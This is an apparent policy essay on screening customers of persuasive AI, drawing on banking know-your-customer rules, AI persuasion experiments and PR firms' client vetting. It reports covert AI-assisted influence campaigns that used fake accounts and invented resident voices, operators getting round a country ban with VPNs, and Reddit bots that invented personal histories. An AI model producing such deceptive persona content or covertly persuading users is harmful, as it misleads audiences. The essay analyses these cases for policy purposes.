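# Customer Screening for Persuasive AI: Lessons from Regulating the Influence Industry

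## What is the influence industry, and what does screening its customers mean?

The influence industry consists of firms paid to change what the public or officials think or do. Public relations (PR) firms, political consultancies, lobbyists and advertising buyers do this openly. Other companies do it covertly, with fake accounts or planted stories. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers now sell to both groups, since almost anyone with an account can use a language model to draft a speech, a press release or several hundred replies to a news story.

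Screening customers means finding out who wants to buy such a service and why, and turning some of them away. The law has required banks to do this for decades, a practice known as know-your-customer, or KYC. Whether a similar duty would make sense for persuasive AI models depends a good deal on how the influence industry works.

### The firms and their customers

PR firms manage the reputations of companies, charities and governments by writing press releases, courting journalists and handling crises. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, political consultancies use surveys and demographic analysis to learn what voters want, then shape a candidate's messages, branding and media appearances. Some also work for corporations that hope to influence legislation, which is similar to the work of lobbyists, who argue a client's case to officials directly. *Political advocacy industry* (Auerbach,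 2024) lists lobbying and political consulting under a single heading. Advertising buyers book television slots and social media space for anyone who can pay, and data brokers sell the lists that campaigns use to decide who sees which message.

The Influence Industry Project's *Pay to Win* is a fairly full inventory of the services sold for election work. Researchers at Tactical Tech, the organisation behind the project, went through more than 800 sources on 500 companies that work for political parties in over 30 countries, and grouped what they sell into 35 services. Some services gather information about voters, such as polling and canvassing. Others work out what to say to whom, and many routine ones deliver the message, from television advertising to bulk texts. The data broker Experian sold data to parties in the UK, the US and Brazil. *The Industry Behind the Influence*, also from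 the project, stresses that Cambridge Analytica, the data firm that dominated the news in 2018, was one of these hundreds of companies.

Many of these firms never deal with the person who ultimately benefits from their work. Tactical Tech's *Who's Working for Your Vote?* describes them as intermediaries, conduits or subcontractors. The principal is the person, company or state the work is meant to benefit, even if someone else signs the contract. An intermediary is any firm or front group between the principal and the people doing the work. Politicians face public scrutiny for their campaigns, but the Influence Industry Project notes that the consultants who choose the tools, audiences and messages do not have to report publicly on their work.

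The covert trade sells influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Archimedes Group, an Israeli firm on the project's list, used fake accounts to disrupt elections in several parts of the world. Much of the trade is more piecemeal. *Disinformation-as-a-Service* (2026), a study of the criminal end of the market, covers more than 25 marketplaces on the open web and 15 on the dark web, where vendors offer engagement, amplification and targeting separately. A buyer can combine these services into a campaign without any one vendor having to know its purpose.

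### Why the same service can help or harm

A health ministry that wants more parents to vaccinate their children might hire an agency to run a campaign. The agency tries several wordings on small groups and keeps the one that persuades the most people (message testing), identifies the districts where vaccination rates are low (targeting), and writes separate versions for anxious first-time parents and for people who distrust the government. Someone who wanted to scare the same parents away from the vaccine would buy the same services.

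Deccan Herald reported that during the COVID-19 pandemic, an agency called Fazze offered social media influencers a script against the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and claimed a London address where there was no sign of such a company. Influencers in Brazil and India then posted videos that echoed the script to hundreds of thousands of viewers. Hiring influencers is an ordinary service, which the Tactical Tech researchers group with branding and direct mail.

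*The Price of Influence* describes a small experiment in which analysts at the security company Recorded Future invented a firm, then hired one vendor from Russian-speaking underground forums to praise it and another to smear it. The two campaigns together cost $6,050 and took only weeks, according to Fortune (2019), and the vendors were about as attentive to their customer as a legitimate PR agency. Because an invented firm has no real public whose opinion could shift, the experiment is evidence of what vendors charge and are willing to do, but not of whether their campaigns change opinions.

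Skills also pass between politics and commerce, though perhaps less than the industry's sales talk implies. The magazine AdExchanger found few public examples beyond Deep Root Analytics, a Republican data agency that had worked on a 2015 campaign with the television company HBO. Political and commercial campaigns do share the digital basics, and one advertising executive told the magazine that almost all political campaigns stick to them.

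A case from the Philippines has both kinds of work coming out of one office. In OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025), investigators at the company behind ChatGPT traced a set of accounts to Comm&Sense Inc, a commercial marketing firm. The users had the model analyse social media posts about President Bongbong Marcos, suggest themes for replies, and then write short comments in bulk, most of which praised him or attacked his vice-president. They also had it write sales pitches for the operation. A minority of the output was plain commercial marketing, and the investigators judged the mixture consistent with a PR firm serving several clients. (The comments did badly. Most of those the investigators found drew no likes, replies or shares at all.)

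Dual use has a limit. The Tactical Tech list classes three services as disruptive: disinformation, inauthentic behaviour and negative campaigning. An honest vaccination drive, for example, does not need invented parents. But a seller who supplies only the wording, or only the list of districts, may never learn that the buyer plans to use invented parents. Examining the wording more closely will not reveal this, so the seller has to know something about the buyer.

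### Know-your-customer rules in banking

Banks face the same difficulty, since a transfer of drug money looks like any other transfer. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required them to report cash transactions above $10,000, identify the people making them and keep records. Later laws added requirements, including mandatory reports of suspicious activity and, in the 2001 Patriot Act, stronger identity checks. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act, describes these changes in its *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*.

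In Switzerland, the banks acted first, adopting a code of conduct in 1977 on identifying customers and their beneficial owners, the real people who own or control customers that are companies. The Swiss Bankers Association's *Combating money laundering* presents the code as pioneering. *Anti-money laundering*, by the campaign group Public Eye, describes it as a response to the Chiasso scandal, over Italian money hidden in Switzerland, and as a clear failure at keeping out questionable clients. Both accounts can be right. The code's main provisions now have the force of an ordinance, and a bank that breaks them risks a fine of up to 10 million Swiss francs.

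International principles also began without legal force. The Basel Committee's *Prevention of Criminal Use of the Banking System* (1988) urged banks to make reasonable efforts to establish who their customers were, and stated expressly that it was not a legal document. A year later the G7 states founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose standards governments now write into their own law. CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, the FATF text as its Caribbean sister body publishes it, contains the whole procedure:

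1. Identify the customer. Banks may not keep anonymous accounts or accounts in obviously fictitious names.
2. Verify the identity against reliable, independent documents or data. If somebody acts on the customer's behalf, the bank checks that person's identity and authority too.
3. Find the beneficial owner, and understand who owns and controls the customer.
4. Record the purpose and intended nature of the relationship.
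5. Monitor what the customer does, and compare it with what the bank knows of the customer's business and, where necessary, the source of the money.
6. Report suspicions to the authorities, without telling the customer. A bank that cannot complete the earlier steps must refuse the business or end it, and consider making a report.

How much work each step takes depends on the risk. A listed company or a public body may get a lighter check. An oddly complicated ownership structure, or payment from an unknown third party, is a warning sign that can call for more information, a senior manager's approval and closer monitoring.

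The American rules show why the third step is harder than it sounds. Under the guidance in FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), a company's beneficial owners are anyone who holds at least 25 percent of it, directly or through other companies, plus one person who runs it. In a worked example, Betty holds 20 percent of a customer through one company and 16⅔ percent through another, so the bank must record her as holding 36⅔ percent, but it need not record Carl, who holds 16⅔ percent. The bank may rely on what the customer's representative tells it, without investigating for itself, unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the answer. Since February 2026 it may also skip the question when an existing customer opens another account, unless such doubts arise or its own risk procedures call for a fresh check.

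This step would often identify the wrong party if applied unchanged to the influence industry. A PR agency's owners are its partners or shareholders, but the principal behind a campaign is the agency's client, who may own no part of the agency.

### Vetting, registration and disclosure

Client vetting is a firm's own decision, before and during a contract, about whether to work for a client and on what. The PR firm Bell Pottinger collapsed in 2017 over its work for one client in South Africa, a client it had been free to refuse. Registration is a duty to the state to enter the firm's name, clients and activities in an official record. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) requires this of people who do political or publicity work for foreign principals. Disclosure is a duty to inform the public or the audience of a message, for example with a "paid for by" line at the foot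 of an advertisement.

A firm can do any of these without the others. A lobbyist may correctly register an unsavoury client, and a consultancy may vet its clients carefully without disclosing what it finds. A KYC rule would make vetting a legal duty with prescribed steps. The seller would receive the information and pass it to the authorities if suspicions arose, but the audience would not see it.

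### Who sees whom in the AI supply chain

AI adds sellers to the chain. In an invented example, a quarry company wants to extend its pit, and the town council will vote on the plan in a month. The company (the principal) hires a PR agency. An agency employee uses a campaign-writing app to order 300 short letters supporting the extension, in the voices of different residents. The firm that built the app adds its own standing instructions and passes the order to a cloud reseller, which gives its customers access to other companies' models. A model trained by one of those companies, the developer, runs on the reseller's servers and writes the letters. One includes the line "My two boys learned their football on a pitch the quarry paid for." The quarry company approves the batch, and the agency sends the letters to the local paper under invented names. The paper's readers are the audience.

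| Party | Sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The cloud reseller | The order, the agency, the quarry company |
| Cloud reseller | The app builder's account, and the order and letters if the contract allows | Which agency placed the order |
| Application builder | The agency's account and the order | Who is paying the agency |
| Agency | The quarry company, the letters and the false names | Anyone hiding behind the quarry company |
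| Principal | The agency and the letters | Which model wrote them |
| Audience | The letter and a false name | Everybody else |

The three facts that matter are who benefits, what the letters are for, and that the residents do not exist. Only the agency and, if it asks, the quarry company know all three.

Contracts determine how much a reseller or developer can see of what customers do with a model, and those contracts change. Amazon Web Services (AWS) resells many developers' models through Bedrock. Under the terms in AWS's *Data retention*, customers can use some models without AWS storing anything. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two models from the developer Anthropic, AWS keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days and may have people review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Anthropic does not receive the text. At the launch in June 2026, however, customers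 had to agree to share their data with Anthropic. This made the security firm Securosis furious, since it believed businesses used Bedrock precisely to keep their data away from developers. Many honest customers want the same privacy that would help hide a covert campaign.

The chain is shorter when an agency has its own account with the developer, as the Philippine firm did. The developer can then see the agency's orders directly, but the principal still tends to stay out of view. OpenAI wrote only of a "presumed" client. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operation that ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Investigators could read the political narratives it was pushing for each client and thought them typical of state-affiliated campaigns, but could not confirm who was behind them.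 Developers may know more than they publish, and these are only the operations they caught. If an agency uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, it can run the model on its own machines without an account, and the developer sees none of its activity.

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, distinguishes two proposals for bringing KYC to AI. In one, cloud companies would check the developers who rent their computers; in the other, AI companies would check their users. The US Commerce Department proposed a version of the first in January 2024, aimed at foreign entities that might train large models on American machines (Nover, *Banking rules are coming to AI*). A rule for persuasion would belong to the second kind. There, BlueDot is concerned with synthetic biology, hacking and weapons manufacture, and far fewer customers have an innocent reason to ask for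 help with these than with marketing.

### Rules on the customer, the use and the content

A seller can restrict who buys, what they do with the product, or what the product may contain. For the quarry letters, a customer rule might bar agencies that will not say whom they are acting for. A use rule would forbid posing as residents; developers put such rules in their usage policies, the contractual terms on what customers may do with a model. A content rule would govern the text, but little in these letters would violate it, and the sentence about the football pitch may even be true.

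A case that OpenAI published in June 2026 involved all three kinds of rule. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. OpenAI has a customer rule against offering its models in China, but the operators got round it with VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from. They had ChatGPT write comments in the voices of ordinary Americans, complaining that data centres were pushing up electricity bills, and posted them on X next to links to genuine news stories. When they asked for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, the model refused under what amounts to a content rule. It wrote the complaints about electricity, which any American might have made sincerely. The problem with those comments was the false identities and the hidden client, which OpenAI dealt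 with under a use rule by banning the accounts after the comments had been posted.

KYC is mainly about who the customer is, but its fourth and fifth steps, purpose and monitoring, also cover how the customer uses the service. A bank can compare a customer's stated purpose with the payments that follow. To do the same, an AI developer, or a reseller acting for it, would have to read some of what customers ask the model to write.

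## How persuasive are current AI models?

Having a developer read what its customers write is expensive and reduces their privacy. That would be hard to justify if a language model added nothing to what an agency's copywriters can already do. Researchers have had models argue about policy with tens of thousands of people, and in the largest recent experiments the models were more persuasive than the humans they competed with. The participants were paid to listen, however, so the result may not hold for unpaid audiences.

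Most of these experiments follow the same design. Participants rate how far they agree with a policy statement, chat by text with a persuader, and rate the statement again. The researchers then compare the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The agreement scale usually runs from 0 to 100, so a 10-point gain might move someone from mild opposition at 45 to mild support at 55.

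### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test so far. Most of the team came from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. Three experiments dealt with ten British policy questions. Software randomly assigned each participant to a human persuader, an AI model or a control chat on a non-political topic, without revealing whether the partner was human. The six models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

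The researchers tried to find strong human competitors and motivate them. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the policy positions they thought they could argue best and paid them to do research. For each conversation, tournament winners and debaters earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI. The top four in each expert group also won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

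| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £12 an hour, £10 for the best tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, prizes, about £8 per conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, prizes, about £8.50 per conversation, 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, prizes, about £10 per conversation, 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
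| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes, a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments did better than the average AI once the analysis allowed for chance. The best, a coached debater, managed 9.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders.

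Coaching helped the debaters only slightly, if at all. They could reread their old conversations, see how far each had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19 percent more words per message and made 54 percent more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which may be due to chance. Compared only with the AI conversations in the same experiment, their gap with the AI shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

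In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to raise donations for Save the Children. Their firm had collected £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that fractions of a pound may reveal little about real giving. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about large gifts, but the canvassers and the AI were seeking the same small donations.

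### Speed, length and the number of claims

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took them about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether this mattered by running a version of the AI that had to write short messages and wait before sending them. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of about 1.7 either way.

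Getting a model to write at a set length took some arithmetic, because models follow word limits only loosely. The researchers reset the target every day. If *E* is the length they wanted on average, *p* the share of conversations already collected and *M* the model's average length so far, the next day's target was

(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

If the goal is an average of 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40 percent of conversations, the target for the rest is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. The constrained AI actually averaged 55 words and 92 seconds.

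The researchers attribute the AI's lead to claim density, the number of fact-checkable statements a persuader fits into a conversation. The unconstrained AI made about 37 and the constrained one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how much they changed people's views. When the analysis controlled for the number of claims, whether the persuader was an AI made no detectable difference. Participants' ratings were consistent with this explanation. They scored the constrained AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower on enjoyment and on feeling understood.

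This is good evidence that volume matters, but weaker evidence about why. The constraint changed length, delay and the number of claims at once, and a correlation between 13 group averages will look stronger than one between individuals. The researchers cannot tell whether each claim adds a little, whether more claims make it likelier that one will matter to the listener, or whether a long list just looks like a strong case. The set-up also slowed the human persuaders, who could not paste text or type while waiting for a reply. A PR office with prepared answers would be faster, so the AI's lead over it might be smaller.

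The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number, and participants were barely more likely to feel that a partner had lied when more of its claims were wrong. Dishonest clients can therefore count on the audience not noticing false claims, so a client who wants to be honest has to check what the model writes.

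### What makes one model more persuasive than another

An earlier study with some of the same authors took models apart to see what their persuasiveness depends on. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain and 707 political issues. Their main results were:

- **Size.** Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training went with about 1.6 points more persuasion.
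- **Later training.** Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The only known difference was in the training that came after the initial stage (post-training).
- **Instructions.** Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values did not do as well.
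- **Personalisation.** Giving the model information about the listener added 0.4 points on average and never more than one. This was the ability that Cambridge Analytica had made famous.

The team also trained models specifically to persuade. They had Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, draft at least 12 replies at each turn of a conversation. A second model chose which one to send, having been trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies change minds. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, similar to that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations did not measurably increase their persuasiveness.

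The small model relied, however, on a version of GPT-4o to pick its replies. The researchers had trained that version through OpenAI's own service, using conversations with tens of thousands of paid participants. A covert operator would need substitutes for both the model and the conversations. A state or a large agency could obtain them, but the experiment does not show that someone with a laptop could get the same results alone.

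Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Fact-checkers, mostly automated, rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to pack in facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Explicitly telling a large Llama model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of producing so many claims.

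Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models with the kind of material campaigns already buy. Their 19,145 participants considered a $15 minimum wage or cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants, and the researchers measured the share who took the desired side. On tuition, a chat with an AI raised that share by 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the video failed to load, so the researchers used an adjusted estimate from an earlier study, which gave 13.6 points for the AI and 5.9 for the advertisement. The study compared whole products, and a chat in which the model writes some 600 words involves more exposure than a short video, so the results do not show that the AI was more persuasive per minute.

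The second experiment ranked three newer models and Grok 4, which had also been in the first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 with 15.6, Gemini 3 with 14.7 and Grok 4 with 11.8, all well above zero. These estimates overlap, though Claude was clearly ahead of Grok on the issue of the minimum wage.

One of Chen and colleagues' findings fits poorly with the idea that a higher density of factual claims makes a model more persuasive. Instructing models to use facts helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, whereas those that urged the listener to do something, such as sign a petition, were. This does not strictly contradict the claim-density result, because Chen and colleagues had a model score the prominence of evidence from 1 to 5 and did not count claims.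 They also did not assign the strategies at random, so the model may have suggested a petition because the listener was already being persuaded. Scientific American reported that chatbots in another experiment, on elections, were less persuasive when they did not use evidence. Chen and colleagues reply that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse in other ways.

The amount of information may also matter less when the aim is action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which conversations with AI had sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions. Conversations dense with information were less effective at this, and a conversation's effect on attitudes was a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. For the donation contest, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore told their model to explain concretely what a gift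 would achieve instead.

### Studies in which AI had no advantage

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness between AI, people and plain text. About 850 Americans with a view on immigration levels either chatted with GPT-4o, chatted with another participant who could earn $1 by moving them towards the middle, or read a list of arguments. The list did slightly better than either conversation.

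With fewer than 300 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gap. Walter also gave the chatbot, the human persuaders and the readers the same arguments, which removed much of the advantage the AI would be expected to gain from packing in more claims. In the far larger British study, where the model was free to use any argument, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

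Linch also cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies, dating from 2023 to 2025, that found no significant difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that results in those studies varied widely, mostly with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. Most likely, older models writing one-off messages were about as persuasive as people, and newer models in live conversation are more persuasive than people. Much of the influence industry's output is still one-off messages, including the invented residents' letters for the quarry.

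### Outside the laboratory

Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk, were paid for it and usually heard only one side, whereas in real campaigns opponents respond and audiences can stop paying attention. The experimental conversations also took place in text between strangers, so the results do not carry over to speeches, phone calls or conversations with neighbours.

The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants, and 2,782 from the three policy experiments responded, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much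 they gave. The 2025 study found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A client who needs votes on a particular day would have to reach people shortly before it, or repeatedly.

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 Americans to use it for everyday tasks. After a month, they secretly instructed it to argue with some of them about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. Another group used the normal chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while the eight weeks of covert persuasion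 moved it by about one. On the researchers' fuller measure of attitudes, the covert persuasion had a tenth of the effect of the open conversation, which was barely distinguishable from zero.

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users it was meant to influence never encountered the idea, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Among users who did encounter it, the estimated effect was still less than a fifth of that of the open conversation, perhaps because a typical hint was 54 words long and the open argument was 212. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less keen to keep using it.

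Velez and colleagues tested what the owner of a chatbot could do to its users. A PR agency that buys access to a model can instead choose the subject and argue as openly as it likes, but it has to find people who will listen. Campaigns tried this by text message in the 2026 US midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but still used chatbots to text voters. According to Tadepalli, one campaign told CBS that 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those kept going for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 conversations of at least an hour.

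The cost of reaching people also limits the savings from AI, which are useful to campaigns but not revolutionary. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, including the cost of reaching them, compared with $100 by traditional means.

Tadepalli goes further and finds no sign of AI persuasion in the election results. Republicans, who paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising, did worse than the polls predicted. This is weak evidence, since a party can do worse than predicted for many reasons and most advertisements are not conversations. His point about covert operations is stronger, because most of those OpenAI has exposed attracted hardly any attention.

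In at least one troubling exception, researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. According to Linch, the bots did better than about 98 percent of human users, and some invented personal histories, such as work as a trauma counsellor. The forum's readers have asked for an argument, so they are close to an ideal audience. But nobody was paying them, and the bots used the kind of false identities that covert firms sell. Overall, Linch places the persuasive ability of current AI, broadly defined, between that of an average person and that of an average professional.

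### What this means for screening

Unlike a rule about pathogens, a rule about persuasion cannot name a specific body of knowledge that it covers. The models that out-argued the debaters were general-purpose products from four companies, and they were instructed to provide information, which a teacher or a health ministry would also ask for. A developer could not remove this ability without making the model worse at explaining things. Models can also be trained specifically to persuade, and a customer who asks for such training might deserve a closer look, but the largest commercial models gained little from it.

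Slowing a model down would not solve the problem either. The constrained AI still matched champion debaters who had prepared for weeks, and many copies of it can run at once. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes platforms whose bots talk to thousands of potential voters simultaneously, while most skilled humans can manage only a few conversations at a time.

If any good model is persuasive, a rule that covered every persuasive model would cover most of the market, and most of the customers affected would be harmless. The field evidence suggests looking instead at what a customer has besides the model. Attention is scarce, and the influence industry already sells it through voter lists, advertising slots, hired influencers and networks of fake accounts. A firm with 200,000 phone numbers and a texting platform can use a model to message people whom a student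 with the same model and prompt could not reach.

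## How do PR firms and political consultancies decide which clients to accept?

PR firms and political consultancies already choose their clients, and the largest have written procedures for doing so. Staff research a prospective client and the work it wants, and refer doubtful cases to a committee. This is the closest precedent for screening the customers of persuasive AI, although the firms publish little about how often they turn clients away.

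### From enquiry to contract

A firm first needs to know whether it already works for a rival of the prospective client. ICCO's *Stockholm Charter* (2003), the code of an international federation of PR trade associations, allows an agency to represent both, but the agency must give the existing client a chance to exercise any rights under its contract before starting work for the new one. The firm also has to avoid people on government sanctions lists, since working for them can be a crime. These checks protect the existing client and the firm, but they reveal little about whether a campaign might harm its audience.

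Identifying the client is harder when somebody else signs the contract. WPP's *Political Activities and Engagement Policy* requires the London-based group's PR, lobbying and advertising agencies around the world to know who the underlying client is before they take on work. They may not represent front groups, meaning supposedly independent organisations that someone else controls in order to mislead. These rules concern the principal, the party the work is done for, rather than the beneficial owners a bank would look for. The policy gives no method for identifying the principal, but it does require background checks on subcontractors doing political work, using the commercial platform Nexis Diligence.

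The same client may want both harmless and objectionable work, so agencies in the group also assess each assignment. WPP's *Working with energy clients* sets criteria for work with companies that extract, sell or burn fossil fuels. Agencies consider whether the work is truthful and whether the client has publicly committed to net-zero emissions. They look more closely at work that targets public officials, or that concerns new oil and gas fields or especially polluting fuels such as coal. An oil company could presumably hire an agency more easily to recruit engineers than to promote a new drilling site. The only outright ban is on work "designed to frustrate the objectives of the Paris Agreement", the 2015 climate treaty, and the agency has to judge for itself what a campaign is designed to do.

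Some firms have stricter rules about countries. McKinsey's *Client selection* describes a policy that the management consultancy tightened in 2019 after a series of scandals. Partners must assess every project by its country, institution, topic, the individuals involved and operational considerations. McKinsey refuses work for defence, intelligence, justice and police bodies in non-democratic countries, with limited exceptions for aid and humanitarian projects. It uses an Economist Intelligence Unit index to decide which countries are democratic, so a partner who wants the fee cannot dispute a country's classification. The policy does not automatically rule out work for a health ministry in a non-democratic country, but the partner would have to weigh the details.

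McKinsey also turns down political parties, advocacy groups and legislatures, and does no lobbying for its clients. It can do without this work because politics was never its main business, but a lobbying firm with the same rule would have to close.

### Who can refuse

McKinsey sends hard cases to a committee of senior leaders, which takes advice from risk, legal and communications staff. Each WPP agency has a risk committee under the agency's chief executive, according to *Our Approach to Sustainability*, part of WPP's 2025 annual report. Certain categories of work must go to that committee or straight to the parent company.

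Outsiders do not know how often this screening leads firms to refuse clients. McKinsey reports that its committee and risk teams review thousands of possible engagements a year and that the committee declines those that fall short, but it does not say how many. WPP's account of its process gives no count either. Even a published figure would be hard to interpret, since a low refusal rate could mean that the committee approves nearly everything or that unsuitable clients do not apply because they expect to be refused. An outsider would need to see the cases to tell which explanation is right.

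A committee is useful because the person who brings in a client has a different stake from everyone else. Suppose a partner owns 5 percent of a PR firm and gets a £50,000 bonus for signing a client. The client will bring the firm £100,000 in profit before the bonus, but there is a 5 percent chance of a scandal that would cost the firm £4 million. The expected loss is £200,000, which is more than the profit, so the firm should refuse. But the partner's share of that loss is only £10,000, so she is better off accepting. These figures are invented, and firms pay their people in different ways, but the problem arises whenever one person gets the reward and the whole firm shares the damage. Junior staff are even more exposed than the other partners, because they get none of the bonus and can lose their jobs in a scandal.

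A committee corrects this only if its members have less to gain from accepting the client than the partner does. An agency's chief executive presumably wants the agency's revenue to grow, and a scandal may also hurt sister agencies that had no part in the decision. Referring the riskiest work to the parent company gives the decision to people who would bear more of the harm.

WPP's code of conduct commits staff to consider whether a client or a piece of work could damage the group's reputation, including through association with human rights abuses. Work damages a reputation only if people find out about it, so this test is weakest against covert influence operations, which may look safe however much harm they do. WPP also bans front groups and misleading work, and these bans apply whether or not anyone is likely to notice.

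### Withdrawing from a contract

The published policies deal mainly with accepting clients, but the best-documented cases are of firms that dropped a client after accepting it. In May 2019, executives from Edelman, one of the world's largest PR firms, went to Florida to pitch to the GEO Group, a private prison company that ran immigration detention centres for the US government. Hsu (2019) reported in the New York Times article *Edelman, Public Relations Giant, Drops Client Over Border Detention Centers* that the GEO Group was already under heavy criticism in the press.

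Edelman's employees learned of the contract in June and began to argue about it on Fishbowl, a networking app for the industry. One was "beyond disturbed", according to extracts that Boing Boing (2019) reprinted, and several thought executives wanted to keep the contract quiet. By the end of July, Edelman had dropped the account.

The main facts about the GEO Group were public before the pitch, so better research into the client would probably not have changed the decision. Only the staff's knowledge of the contract was new. Staff knowledge is an unreliable safeguard, because it depends on somebody hearing about the contract and on management caring what employees think. Marszalek (2019) contrasted Edelman with the agency Ogilvy, which was still in a public row over its work for the US border protection agency.

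In January 2022, Edelman announced the results of a later, more systematic review of its clients, this one focused on climate. Marketing-Interactive's *Edelman to 'part ways' with clients that do not meet new climate standards* reports that Edelman reviewed more than 330 clients and looked closely at 20 with high emissions. It found clients with no public position on the Paris Agreement and a few with no net-zero goals. It mostly hoped to keep these clients and change the work, arguing that it could do more good with "a seat at the table", but it expected to part ways "in a few instances". It declined to discuss individual clients, citing confidentiality, so outsiders could not tell from its announcement whether any of them left.

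Confidentiality also skews what is known about refusals. When a firm quietly declines an enquiry, nobody outside hears about it, whereas a staff revolt reaches the newspapers. The public cases therefore probably exaggerate the role of employees and journalists.

### What the trade codes demand

Firms that belong to a trade association must also follow its code. The Public Relations and Communications Association (PRCA), based in London, has both companies and individuals as members. The Public Relations Society of America (PRSA) sets out its code for individual practitioners in *Ethics for an Evolving Profession*. Members of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) sign its *Professional Code of Ethics* every year.

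| Body | Whom the code binds | Who may complain | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRCA | Member companies and individual members | Anyone, normally within a year | Censure, training, changes to procedure, suspension for up to three years, removal |
| AAPC | Active members | Anyone, within 180 days of learning of the conduct | Reprimand, censure, loss of awards or posts, suspension, termination of membership |
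| PRSA | Individual members | No enforcement system since 2000 | Expulsion, only after a conviction or a government sanction |
| ICCO | Affiliated associations and their member agencies | No procedure in the charter | None in the charter |

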